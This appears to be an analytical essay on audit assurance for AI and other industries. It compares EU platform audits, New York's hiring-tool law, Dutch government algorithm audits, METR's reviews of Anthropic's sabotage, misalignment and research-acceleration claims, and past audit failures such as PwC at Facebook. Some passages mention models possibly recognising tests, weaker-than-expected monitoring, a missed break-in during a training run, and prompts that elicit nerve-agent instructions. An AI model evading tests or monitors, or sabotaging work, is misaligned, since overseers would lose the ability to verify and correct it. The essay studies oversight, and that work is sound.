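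The amount of work also depends on the company. Accountants think of it roughly like this:

risk of wrongly approving the accounts = risk that they contain a serious error × risk that the auditor misses it

The standards don't set a number, but suppose the auditor will accept a 5% chance that the accounts contain a serious error the auditor misses. If a well-run company has a 10% chance of a serious error, the auditor can miss half of such errors. At a badly run company with a 50% chance, the auditor can miss only one in ten, and has to test much more to give the same assurance. Nobody can estimate well either the chance of a catastrophe caused by frontier AI or the chance that an auditor would miss the danger, which makes it hard to give reasonable assurance about that risk.

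The audits that EU law requires of large online platforms must end in one of three set opinions, but evaluators of frontier models have no standard wording for their conclusions, so their wording can be a poor guide to how much they checked. Apollo's July statement that it had found no evidence of a substantially higher risk from Sol sounds like limited assurance. METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment claim expresses agreement, which sounds stronger. But in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and call their review "relatively lightweight".

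### Four levels for frontier AI

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. The two levels accountants use mainly reflect how much work the auditor did, while the AI levels also reflect how much of the company the auditor examined and how much the conclusion depends on the company's honesty.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues describe this as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI in general. AAL-2 requires the auditor to have more access to non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

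At AAL-3, the auditor makes even fewer assumptions than at AAL-2. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out deception by the company on anything that would materially change the conclusion. According to the proposal, which calls for research and early pilots at the leading companies, neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

For Brackwell, an AAL-1 audit might use whatever application records the company hands over. In an AAL-2 audit, the auditor might also read complaints and internal test results and question the staff who produced those results. For something like AAL-4, the auditor would need to get applications directly from employers and run the tool on computers that Brackwell doesn't control, to spot doctored records. This is feasible for a small hiring tool but much harder for a frontier developer, because nearly all the evidence about a training run is on the developer's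 own machines.

METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report is an example of a lower level of assurance. METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions METR expected its assessment to depend on, and could not publish the answers at the time. A checklist helps because a company that wants to mislead the auditor has to lie outright instead of staying quiet, but the auditor still has to take the company's word.

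Higher levels of assurance will generally take longer, because the auditor has to verify things it would otherwise accept. A long audit is no help if its conclusion is out of date when published, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine slow-changing matters such as governance and safety culture in depth from time to time, carry out extra reviews after a new release or serious incident, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically.

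### METR's report on research at Anthropic

METR's eleven-week study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows how difficult it is to report on confidential evidence. The small team held about fifteen interviews and saw measurements from training, benchmark scores of internal models, Anthropic's analyses of the speedup, and forecasts for a future model.

METR's estimate that the pace doubled is relative to March 2024 to October 2025 and covers only well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not be surprised if the multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase in pace.

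The main public evidence is an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which could explain the gap. The benchmarks are also becoming too easy, which makes further progress harder to measure.

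On this evidence alone, a reader could defend a figure as low as 1.1 or as high as 2.9. Most of METR's reasons for settling on about two are redacted. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

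METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were quite unsure about them. This ambiguity matters more than the number of redactions, because readers have to trust METR's judgment about how to weigh the evidence. If Anthropic had withheld one clear measurement, readers would only have to trust that METR had read it correctly.

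The most alarming finding is also the hardest for readers to check. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that one of METR's central conclusions was that it observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't judge how well METR searched for them.

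METR disclosed other weaknesses. It had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The analysis was never finished, so no redaction marks the gap, and readers know about it only because METR told them. One member of METR's team had also received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. The older reports in the audit-card survey nearly always omitted facts like these.

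### The request from Parliament

On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic asking for the full report and the reasons for the redactions. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but declined to provide the full report or the missing information. White said the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

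Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title. He now asked Anthropic to share the unredacted report confidentially by December 11. He recognised the case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that this did not justify withholding them from a committee that could read them in confidence. He also thought that White's reasoning added to concerns that frontier companies put competition ahead of public safety.

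Byrne is right that White's explanation doesn't answer the second request. White's concern is what other developers could learn, and they would learn nothing from a confidential reading unless somebody leaked it. The stakes of a leak are high, though. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was planning what could be the largest share offering ever. A committee of politicians also may not learn much from evidence that METR's specialists found ambiguous.

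The AI Security Institute might be a better reader. It has the technical staff and already works with Anthropic on model safety, and it could tell the committee whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions without passing on the details.

### Who controls publication

Contracts can give a company several kinds of control over an auditor's report. The mildest is a right to correct errors. A right to redact is more serious, though readers can still learn that something is missing. A right of veto lets the company block the report, and outsiders may never hear of it. Anthropic had the right to redact and to veto METR's October review. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it used neither right and that its feedback led only to minor changes.

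Companies can distort the public record even if they only occasionally block publication of an audit. Suppose auditors complete ten audits, three of them with adverse findings, and the companies block two of those three. Readers then see eight reports, one of them adverse, and would think that one audit in eight finds a serious problem, when the true figure is three in ten.

In September, Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the companies' private negotiations, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were worried about trade secrets, especially that evaluators working inside one company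 might take its secrets to another. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the Reuters account, adds that OpenAI defended cuts as protecting confidential information.

The concern about rivals is reasonable, because a few evaluators work with most of the leading developers. But the proposed protections have drawbacks. Having company employees observe evaluators at work could make staff less willing to speak frankly. Another proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If the ban covered whole organisations, METR would struggle to repeat its study of four companies.

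Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. This seems to have happened in the acceleration study. A forecast of a future model's abilities would help a competitor and is also relevant to how dangerous the model might be.

METR handles redactions by telling readers about them. For both of its November reports on Anthropic, METR had the right to reveal whether the company had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. In its earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tried to indicate wherever non-public evidence had informed its conclusions. Every evaluator should ask for these rights, since granting them is a very small burden for a company.

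Disclosure has limits, however. In that earlier review, METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to omit the non-public evidence. For its report on four companies, METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. Any careful author would do the same, but a reader can't tell how much of this restraint came from good judgment and how much from a wish to stay on good terms with the companies. METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

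### Whether readers need to see the evidence

In September, six weeks before the acceleration report came out, Cotra argued for publishing the evidence, which she calls "evidence transparency". Under her proposal, outside scientists would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they could form their own views on the difficult scientific questions.

She gives two reasons besides making evaluators easier to judge. Companies need to know in detail how their competitors handle safety problems, and they learn this mainly from public documents because sharing it privately is socially and legally difficult. Scientists outside the industry also need the evidence to take part in setting standards. They have much less to gain from rapid progress than company employees do, so they would probably weigh safety against speed differently.

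She accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but left out the prompts and code. Even so, she thought a careful reader could interpret that report about as well as she could, which was not true of the acceleration report.

The usual reply is that someone allowed to see confidential evidence can check it for everyone else. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that publication alone can create well-founded trust, since many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They would publish a summary or redacted version and give the full report to the company's board and executives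 and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions in the acceleration report but accepts them as a condition of getting it. He suggests that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

A second reader, such as the AI Security Institute, could go beyond approving METR's work by examining the same evidence and writing down its own estimate before seeing METR's reasoning. If it also arrived at about two, the public would have good reason to trust the figure without learning any secrets. An estimate of 1.2 would show that the evidence doesn't settle the question. METR has already done something similar at an earlier stage, when it read Anthropic's private risk report and found it less certain than the public one.

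The second reader has to be independent of the first for this to work. If each has a 20% chance of misjudging the evidence and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong only 4% of the time. If they trained in the same circles and share the same assumptions, both could be wrong up to 20% of the time. The company shouldn't choose the second reader either, for the same reasons it shouldn't choose the first.

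A check by a second reader would be enough for Brackwell, where anyone competent can recalculate a ratio. It would work less well for a judgment such as METR's on bottlenecks, because there is no settled method and two experts might agree only because they make the same mistake. It also would not serve Cotra's other two purposes, because competitors and outside scientists would still see none of the evidence. Cotra's argument is stronger for frontier AI, but a confidential check is much better than none, and a company could arrange one within weeks.

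Time should make some of this conflict easier to resolve. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is that the material could help other developers catch up, but at the current pace of AI development, much of it will probably be of little use to them in a year or two. If redactions had an expiry date, outsiders could eventually compare METR's conclusions with the evidence behind them. That would be too late to influence decisions about the models in question, but it would help readers decide how far to trust METR's later reports.

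## What routine audits find

Published audits of online platforms and government algorithms have often found problems, contrary to the common belief that routine audits find little. Auditors reported at least one breach at 18 of the 19 platforms in the first round of audits under EU law, and Dutch state auditors failed six of the nine algorithms they examined. Most of these findings concern procedures and records. Auditors have much less often reached adverse conclusions on the hardest questions, such as whether a platform's algorithms harm its users or whether a frontier model could contribute to a catastrophe.

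### New York's hiring-tool law

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 5, 2023. It covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

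impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If the tool gives scores instead of recommendations, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scored above the median.

Take Brackwell's 11,900 applicants, with the duplicate records removed, and suppose for simplicity that all of them are either Black or white.

| Group | Applicants | Recommended | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
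|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 5,000 | 1,400 | 28.0% | 1.00 |
| White women | 3,300 | 792 | 24.0% | 0.86 |
| Black men | 2,100 | 448 | 21.3% | 0.76 |
| Black women | 1,500 | 264 | 17.6% | 0.63 |

The ratio for Black women is 17.6% / 28.0% = 0.63. For women as a whole it is 0.85, so an auditor who compared results only by sex would have missed most of the gap.

The law doesn't set a minimum ratio. An employer could post the 0.63 ratio, keep using the tool and still comply, although a rejected applicant might cite the figure in a discrimination suit. Since no result counts as a failure, the exercise is closer to a measurement than an audit. The law also doesn't cover age or disability, and it doesn't require results by job, so Brackwell's problem with warehouse supervisors would not appear.

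Auditors and employers have a lot of discretion over the data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they may exclude particular periods from the records as long as they disclose this. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists data reliability and the impact ratio itself among the law's critical problems. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino run an audit firm that sells software for these audits, so they know the work well but also have a product to promote.

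Few employers have posted the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports (under 5% of employers) and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because an employer with no covered tool has nothing to post, and employers largely decide for themselves whether a tool is covered. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer has broken the law or is exempt from it, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

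Nobody can reliably describe the spread of results under the law as a whole. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from the law's bias audits, but outsiders can study only the audits that employers have posted. An employer who gets a bad ratio has an obvious reason to decide that the law doesn't cover the tool and leave the audit unposted.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation. The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the department had missed, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for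 employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews and poor handling of complaints.

These 17 are possible violations, and a single company could account for several. They don't show that any tool was biased, because a bad ratio isn't a violation, but they suggest that the department's reviewers were missing most violations. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department committed to adopting most of them.

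### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the Dutch government's spending and performance, had published a much more conclusive set of audits three years earlier. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022) compared nine algorithms that public bodies were using with a list of basic requirements covering governance, the model and its data, privacy, security and ethics.

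Three of the nine algorithms met all the requirements. The failures in the other six ranged from weak control over the algorithm's performance to possible bias, data leaks and unauthorised access. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in a system that predicts where and when crime is likely. The office responsible for identity documents could not verify for itself whether its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly, because it had outsourced the work.

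Most of these are failures of control. The auditors showed that the police didn't know whether their system was biased, which is a serious criticism but doesn't establish whether it was. The auditors also examined only nine algorithms, which they chose themselves, so the results can't be used to estimate a failure rate for the whole government.

In *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024), the same auditors surveyed 70 public bodies, which reported using or trying out 433 AI systems. Only about 5% of these were in the public register of algorithms that the government had since set up, and the bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half. The auditors relied on the bodies' own answers and did not audit each system, but the results suggest that the weak controls found in 2022 were not limited to the six algorithms that failed.

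The Dutch auditors had two advantages over those in New York. They checked algorithms against requirements that an algorithm could fail, and the bodies they audited had not hired them and could not decide whether to publish the results.

### Yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

The largest set of routine audits covers online platforms, which use AI to recommend posts, target advertising and remove illegal content. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) explains that outsiders had long wanted a way to verify what platforms report about themselves. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act now requires every platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit each year and publish the report.

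The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty in the act that applies to the platform. The conclusion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", or the auditor can decline to give one, which is called a disclaimer. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Any result other than "positive" should come with recommendations, and the platform must then report whether it has carried them out.

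| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms with an overall opinion | 19 | 21 |
| Overall opinion negative | 18 | 19 |
| Duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

Compact's *From regulation to reality* reports the overall results of the first round, in which Wikipedia was the only platform without a negative opinion. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports the results of the second, in which Stripchat, an adult video site, received a fully positive opinion and Snapchat received a positive one with comments. The shares for individual duties come from KPMG (2026), one of the accounting firms that carry out these audits.

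The same audits can therefore support opposite headlines. A critic can say that nine platforms in ten failed in 2025, and a platform can say that auditors objected to only 6% of duties. Both are right, because each platform has many duties and needs only one failure for a negative opinion. Suppose a platform has 60 duties and a 6% chance of failing each, independently of the others. Then

chance of at least one failure = 1 − 0.94^60 ≈ 98%

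so nearly every platform would get a negative opinion even if auditors rarely objected to anything.

Negative conclusions also vary widely in severity. The auditor's report on the Google Play app store (Google, 2025) distinguishes duties that the company didn't comply with from those it partly complied with, and labels some of the partial failures as already fixed. Simply counting negative conclusions would treat a form that Google corrected in March the same as a duty it ignored all year. KPMG found that content moderation received more negative conclusions than any other subject in the second round of audits.

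KPMG describes the change between the rounds as a steady improvement. Some of it probably is, since platforms had a year to act on the recommendations. But four platforms were new in the second round, so the figures cover somewhat different groups. The three shares also add up to 100% in each round, so KPMG has apparently left out disclaimers, which are cases where auditors gave no conclusion on a duty.

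Leaving out the duties an auditor declines to judge can make a large difference to the results. Suppose a platform has 60 duties, and its auditor passes 43, fails 3 and declines to judge 14. Of the 46 duties judged, the platform failed 6.5%, so it can advertise a pass rate of 93%. But the auditor cleared it on only 72% of all 60 duties.

### The same duty, read differently

Ernst & Young (EY) declined to judge 14 provisions at Facebook in the first round, according to Holznagel (2025) in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*. KPMG skipped six at TikTok. In both cases the European Commission, which enforces the act against the largest platforms, was already investigating. EY reasoned that the Commission might hold important evidence that the auditor hadn't seen. Holznagel finds no legal basis for this, and notes that EY itself reported full cooperation from Facebook. The result is odd in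 any case, because a regulator's suspicion ought to make an audit more useful.

FTI Consulting, which audited X (formerly Twitter), gave its conclusions even though the Commission was also investigating X, including on Articles 34 and 35. These articles require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks" to areas such as public health, fundamental rights and civic debate. FTI found that X had not properly analysed how its recommendation algorithm, moderation and advertising affected these risks. X also said it had assessed the risks from its use of data, but could not produce the assessment.

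*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) compared all 19 first-round reports on these two articles. X was the only company with a negative conclusion. Four platforms (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok) got disclaimers, and most of the rest got "positive" or "positive with comments". The favourable conclusions mostly meant that the platform had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk it identified to some remedy, but they didn't mean that the auditor had looked for the risks and found them under control.

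X rejected FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. It then hired a different auditor, BDO, which belongs to an industry group that advises members not to judge compliance with duties under investigation. BDO followed that advice, so its 2025 report gave no conclusions on the duties that had received negative ones in 2024, and readers can't tell from it whether X had fixed anything.

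Holznagel concedes that X may simply have complied less than other platforms, so FTI's harsher report doesn't prove that FTI was the better auditor. X's change to BDO is more informative, because the platform stayed the same and the auditor's policy clearly determined whether it reached a conclusion. Albert sees a risk that companies will capture the whole audit system by switching auditors in this way. One switch is little evidence for that, and most platforms kept their auditors. But letting companies choose their auditors is the same weakness that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat, where plants could choose who measured their pollution.

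Auditors also differed on what counts as compliance. The act requires terms and conditions in plain, user-friendly language, and FTI applied specific readability tests to X's. For Facebook, EY generally used the text of the law as its criterion and added Facebook's own definitions where it had any. EY's contract excluded "opinions of legal interpretation". Facebook defined "timely" handling of a user's appeal as 72 hours, and "frequently" posting illegal content as seven violations in a year. These definitions may be reasonable, but an auditor who accepts them is checking whether Facebook follows its own interpretation of the law.

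This can hide simple problems. Large platforms must offer users a feed that doesn't rely on profiling them. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram didn't remember when a user had chosen this feed. EY didn't mention the problem, and Holznagel suggests that it never asked what an effective choice would require. Separately, DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms and found that the audit reports varied significantly in how they documented one narrow duty, to let influencers label their posts as advertising.

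The auditors were most cautious about the AI itself. EY declined to give any opinion or assurance about how YouTube designs, runs and monitors its algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements about TikTok and LinkedIn. EY did check that the main factors in YouTube's recommendation code matched the public description, which is useful but has little bearing on whether the recommendations do harm.

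Regulators have acted on some of the same subjects. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over advertising transparency and misleading verification badges, and TikTok made binding commitments on advertising. The Commission makes its own legal findings, so these outcomes can't be credited to the audits. The third round of audits, for 2025–2026, also covers a code of conduct on disinformation and new rules on researchers' access to data.

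### Published findings on frontier models

Frontier developers have no equivalent yearly audit. The closest thing to a record is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center in which Stephen Casper and three colleagues counted what outside evaluators had published. Casper also led the 2024 paper on why auditors need more than black-box access.

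They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings. They then sorted the findings by a set of rules:

- A finding was adverse if it was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. There were 211 of these.
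- There were 179 findings that met criteria for significant risk, which the researchers had set in advance.
- A company had responded if it publicly documented a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. This was true of 25 of the 179 findings. The other 154, or 86%, had no such response.

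About 19% of the findings were adverse. This isn't the share of models that failed, because evaluators report several findings about one model and return to some models repeatedly. The 211 adverse findings came from at most 211 of the 449 reports, so at least 238 reports, more than half, contained no serious hazard by this definition. Those reports could still describe other serious problems. Developers' safety frameworks concentrate on catastrophic risks, so a damning report on racial bias could add nothing to the 211.

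The 86% figure is easy to misread because a developer's fix doesn't always count as a response. Suppose an evaluator finds that a certain kind of prompt gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, and the developer adds a filter. This counts as a response only if the developer announces the filter and credits the evaluator, for example in its next system card.

Developers can have decent reasons for keeping quiet. Describing a fix may help people get around it. The company may have found the same fault itself and see no reason to credit anyone else. Some findings date from August 2026, so companies had less than three months to fix the problem and write about it before the study came out.

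The public record therefore shows that companies responded to at least 14% of the significant findings. If they had also fixed half of the remaining 154 without saying so publicly, the true figure would be (25 + 77) / 179, or 57%, and the count can't rule that out. Casper and his colleagues conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in a way that outsiders can attribute and verify.

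The result still matters, because a customer or regulator who can't tell whether a fault was fixed or ignored has to assume that it may still be there. A company could usually say which in a sentence. Governments did little more with the findings. The researchers documented some use in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. They want formal duties to respond, modelled on those in industries such as energy and finance.

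A retest would be better evidence of a fix than any announcement. If the next version refuses the nerve-agent prompt, the developer has probably fixed something, whether or not it credited anyone. If the prompt still works, a published response has very little value as evidence.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk claims

METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments about catastrophic risk at least five times, so these reviews are the closest thing to a routine audit of a frontier developer.

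| Date | Anthropic's claim | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed that the risk was low, with reservations about the reasoning |
| March 2026 | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed, and found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places |
| May 2026 | Very low risk from automated research | Did not think the report adequately supported this |
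| October 2026 | Low risk from misaligned models | Agreed as a best guess, but found the case for it inadequate |
| November 2026 | Low risk from automated research | Agreed, but thought a warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |

METR has not concluded in any of these reviews that the risk was high, but it has objected to some part of the argument every time. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the claim that neither Opus 4.6 nor any less capable Anthropic model posed more than a very low risk by automating research in any field.

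The gap between the verdict and the argument is widest in the October review. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that undetected severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

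Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods in use would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have guessed.

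METR's agreement with Anthropic about a model's safety may not hold for next year's models, so the reason for the agreement matters as much as the agreement itself. If a model is safe because it is well aligned, a more capable successor trained the same way may be safe too. But if it is safe only because it isn't capable enough to do much damage, that protection shrinks with every release.

### Four explanations of a clean result

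When an auditor reports no serious problem, there may be none to find. It is also possible that a problem lies outside the audit's scope, that the auditor looked in the right place and missed it, or that the auditor found it but readers were never told. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same audit, and different evidence bears on each.

| Explanation | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|
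| No fault | Another auditor, using a different method and good access, also finds nothing |
| Narrow scope | A comparison of the report's scope with complaints, incidents and known risks |
| Weak detection | A second examination of the same items, or a test with a planted fault |
| Selective publication | A list of all the audits begun, to compare with those published |

Narrow scope is the easiest limitation to check, because a decent report states what the auditor examined. EY's reports, for example, state that they don't cover the algorithms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar limitation in outside tests of frontier models, which have mostly used external interfaces before release and so provide little scrutiny of developers' internal systems and practices.

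Someone has to repeat an audit to find out how much it missed. The Comptroller's audit in New York is the clearest example here. If all 17 possible violations were real, and so was the one the department reported, the department had found 1 of 18, or about 6%. If only half of the 17 were real, it had found roughly 11%. Either way, a clean review by the department would have been poor evidence that a company complied. The repeat readings in Gujarat served the same purpose. When no one has repeated an audit, a reader can still ask how large the sample was, since a small sample can miss a rare fault even when the auditor makes no mistakes.

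Scope and detection can be hard to separate. The fourth break-in that Anthropic missed in July could be called a case of weak detection, because the search was supposed to find every run with internet access. But the relevant transcripts were never selected for review, so it was also a problem of scope.

Selective publication is the hardest for an outsider to spot because the missing audits are the evidence. New York could investigate it by requiring a random sample of employers to hand over every audit they have commissioned. If the unpublished ratios were much worse than the published ones, employers would have been hiding bad results. Researchers could also check whether published ratios cluster just above the four-fifths threshold. A cluster would suggest selective publication but not prove it, because vendors may adjust their tools until they reach 0.8. Partial publication raises a similar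 problem. METR could publish its main conclusions about the pace of research at Anthropic but not most of the evidence behind them.

The absence of a fault can't be observed directly, so it becomes more believable only as other explanations for a clean audit become less so. Stripchat, for example, received a fully positive opinion. Selective publication is an unlikely explanation, because the law requires platforms to publish their audits, although they may remove confidential details. Readers can check the scope by reading the list of duties the auditor judged. The remaining possibilities are that Stripchat complied with all of them or that its auditor missed something. A reader can't tell which from the report alone, so someone would have to test the site again.

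## Serious failures that audits did not reveal

A second examination can show what an audit missed, but few audits get one. More often, a disaster reveals the missed fault, and people then tend to blame whoever gave the all-clear.

An audit has failed, and the auditor deserves blame, if the fault existed when the auditor looked, it was within the audit's scope, and reasonable work would have found it. For example, the audit has failed if the contract with Brackwell covers each large job category and the auditor forgets to calculate the ratio for warehouse supervisors. If the contract covers only the ratio for all jobs combined, the auditor has done the agreed work, and whoever chose the scope is to blame. If version 3.2 treats women fairly but version 3.3 doesn't, an audit of version 3.2 could not have found the fault. A woman whom the tool wrongly rejects is equally badly off in all three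 cases, but a better auditor would have helped her only in the first.

"Reasonable work" is the hardest part of the definition to apply, because faults look obvious in hindsight. If Brackwell forged its records well enough to fool a careful auditor, the auditor would not have failed in this sense, but an auditor who never checked those records against outside sources probably would have failed.

### PwC and Facebook

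Facebook settled a privacy case with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2011. The resulting order required it to have an outside firm assess its privacy practices every two years, and Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC. One assessment covered February 12, 2015 to February 11, 2017, according to Firstpost's *Facebook's privacy practices were cleared by PwC*. PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" that users' information was protected. Reasonable assurance is the higher of the two levels that accountants offer.

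During those years Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, held personal data harvested from Facebook. EPIC (2018), a privacy group, reports that the harvesting affected 87 million users and took place in 2014–2016, which overlaps with the periods of both the 2015 and the 2017 assessments. Most of the public learned about it in March 2018, when the *Observer* and *The New York Times* published the account of Christopher Wylie, a former employee of the consultancy. EPIC then requested the assessments under freedom-of-information law and obtained a redacted copy of the 2017 one.

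According to MIT Technology Review, Facebook learned of the fault in late 2015, more than a year before the assessment period ended.

It is less clear whether the fault was in scope. The FTC's order barred Facebook from misrepresenting how far it made users' data accessible to third parties, or what it did to verify those parties' privacy protections. But MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* quotes the end of PwC's opinion, which bases its conclusion on the privacy programme "set forth in Management's Assertion", so PwC compared Facebook's controls with Facebook's own description of them. If that description included few restrictions on outside apps, an app could take millions of people's data without any control failing.

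MIT Technology Review reported that outsiders did not know whether Facebook had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica, so it is also hard to say what a reasonable audit would have found. If PwC knew, its clean opinion is very hard to defend. If PwC asked about known misuse of data and Facebook hid it, Facebook is mostly to blame. If PwC never asked, it skipped one of the most basic questions in a privacy audit. The public evidence is inconclusive, but this was probably an audit failure, made easier by weak criteria.

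The FTC was supposed to approve and monitor the process, but the Daily Herald reported that the agency's own leaders and veterans saw potential conflicts of interest in the arrangement. The paper quoted William Kovacic, a former commissioner, as saying of this kind of oversight that "we've been trying to do it on the cheap". In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and issued a new order requiring the assessor to gather and test its own evidence rather than rely primarily on management's assertions.

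### The factory in Karachi

On August 20, 2012, the Italian certification company RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, under SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* reports that two inspectors visited the factory and found that it met the standard in nine areas, including health and safety.

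On September 11 a fire trapped hundreds of workers in the building, which had barred windows and just one open exit. Some jumped from upper floors. *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) reports that more than 250 people died. A Pakistani court convicted two men of arson in 2020, but the arson doesn't excuse the state of the building, since workers need to be able to escape a fire whoever starts it.

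RINA argued that the factory complied with the standard when it was audited, about two months before the fire, and that the fault arose afterward. It pointed to photographs taken after the fire, which appeared to show conditions substantially different from those its auditors had seen.

The photographs may well show a difference, but the factory could have created it by hiding a fault during audits. Aleem Ahmed, who had worked at the factory for five years, told the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group, that managers installed fire extinguishers only on the days when auditors came. If so, the fault did not arise after the audit. The bars and blocked exits are even less likely to be late changes. An owner could fit bars and block doors within two months, but much of this was probably already there in the summer.

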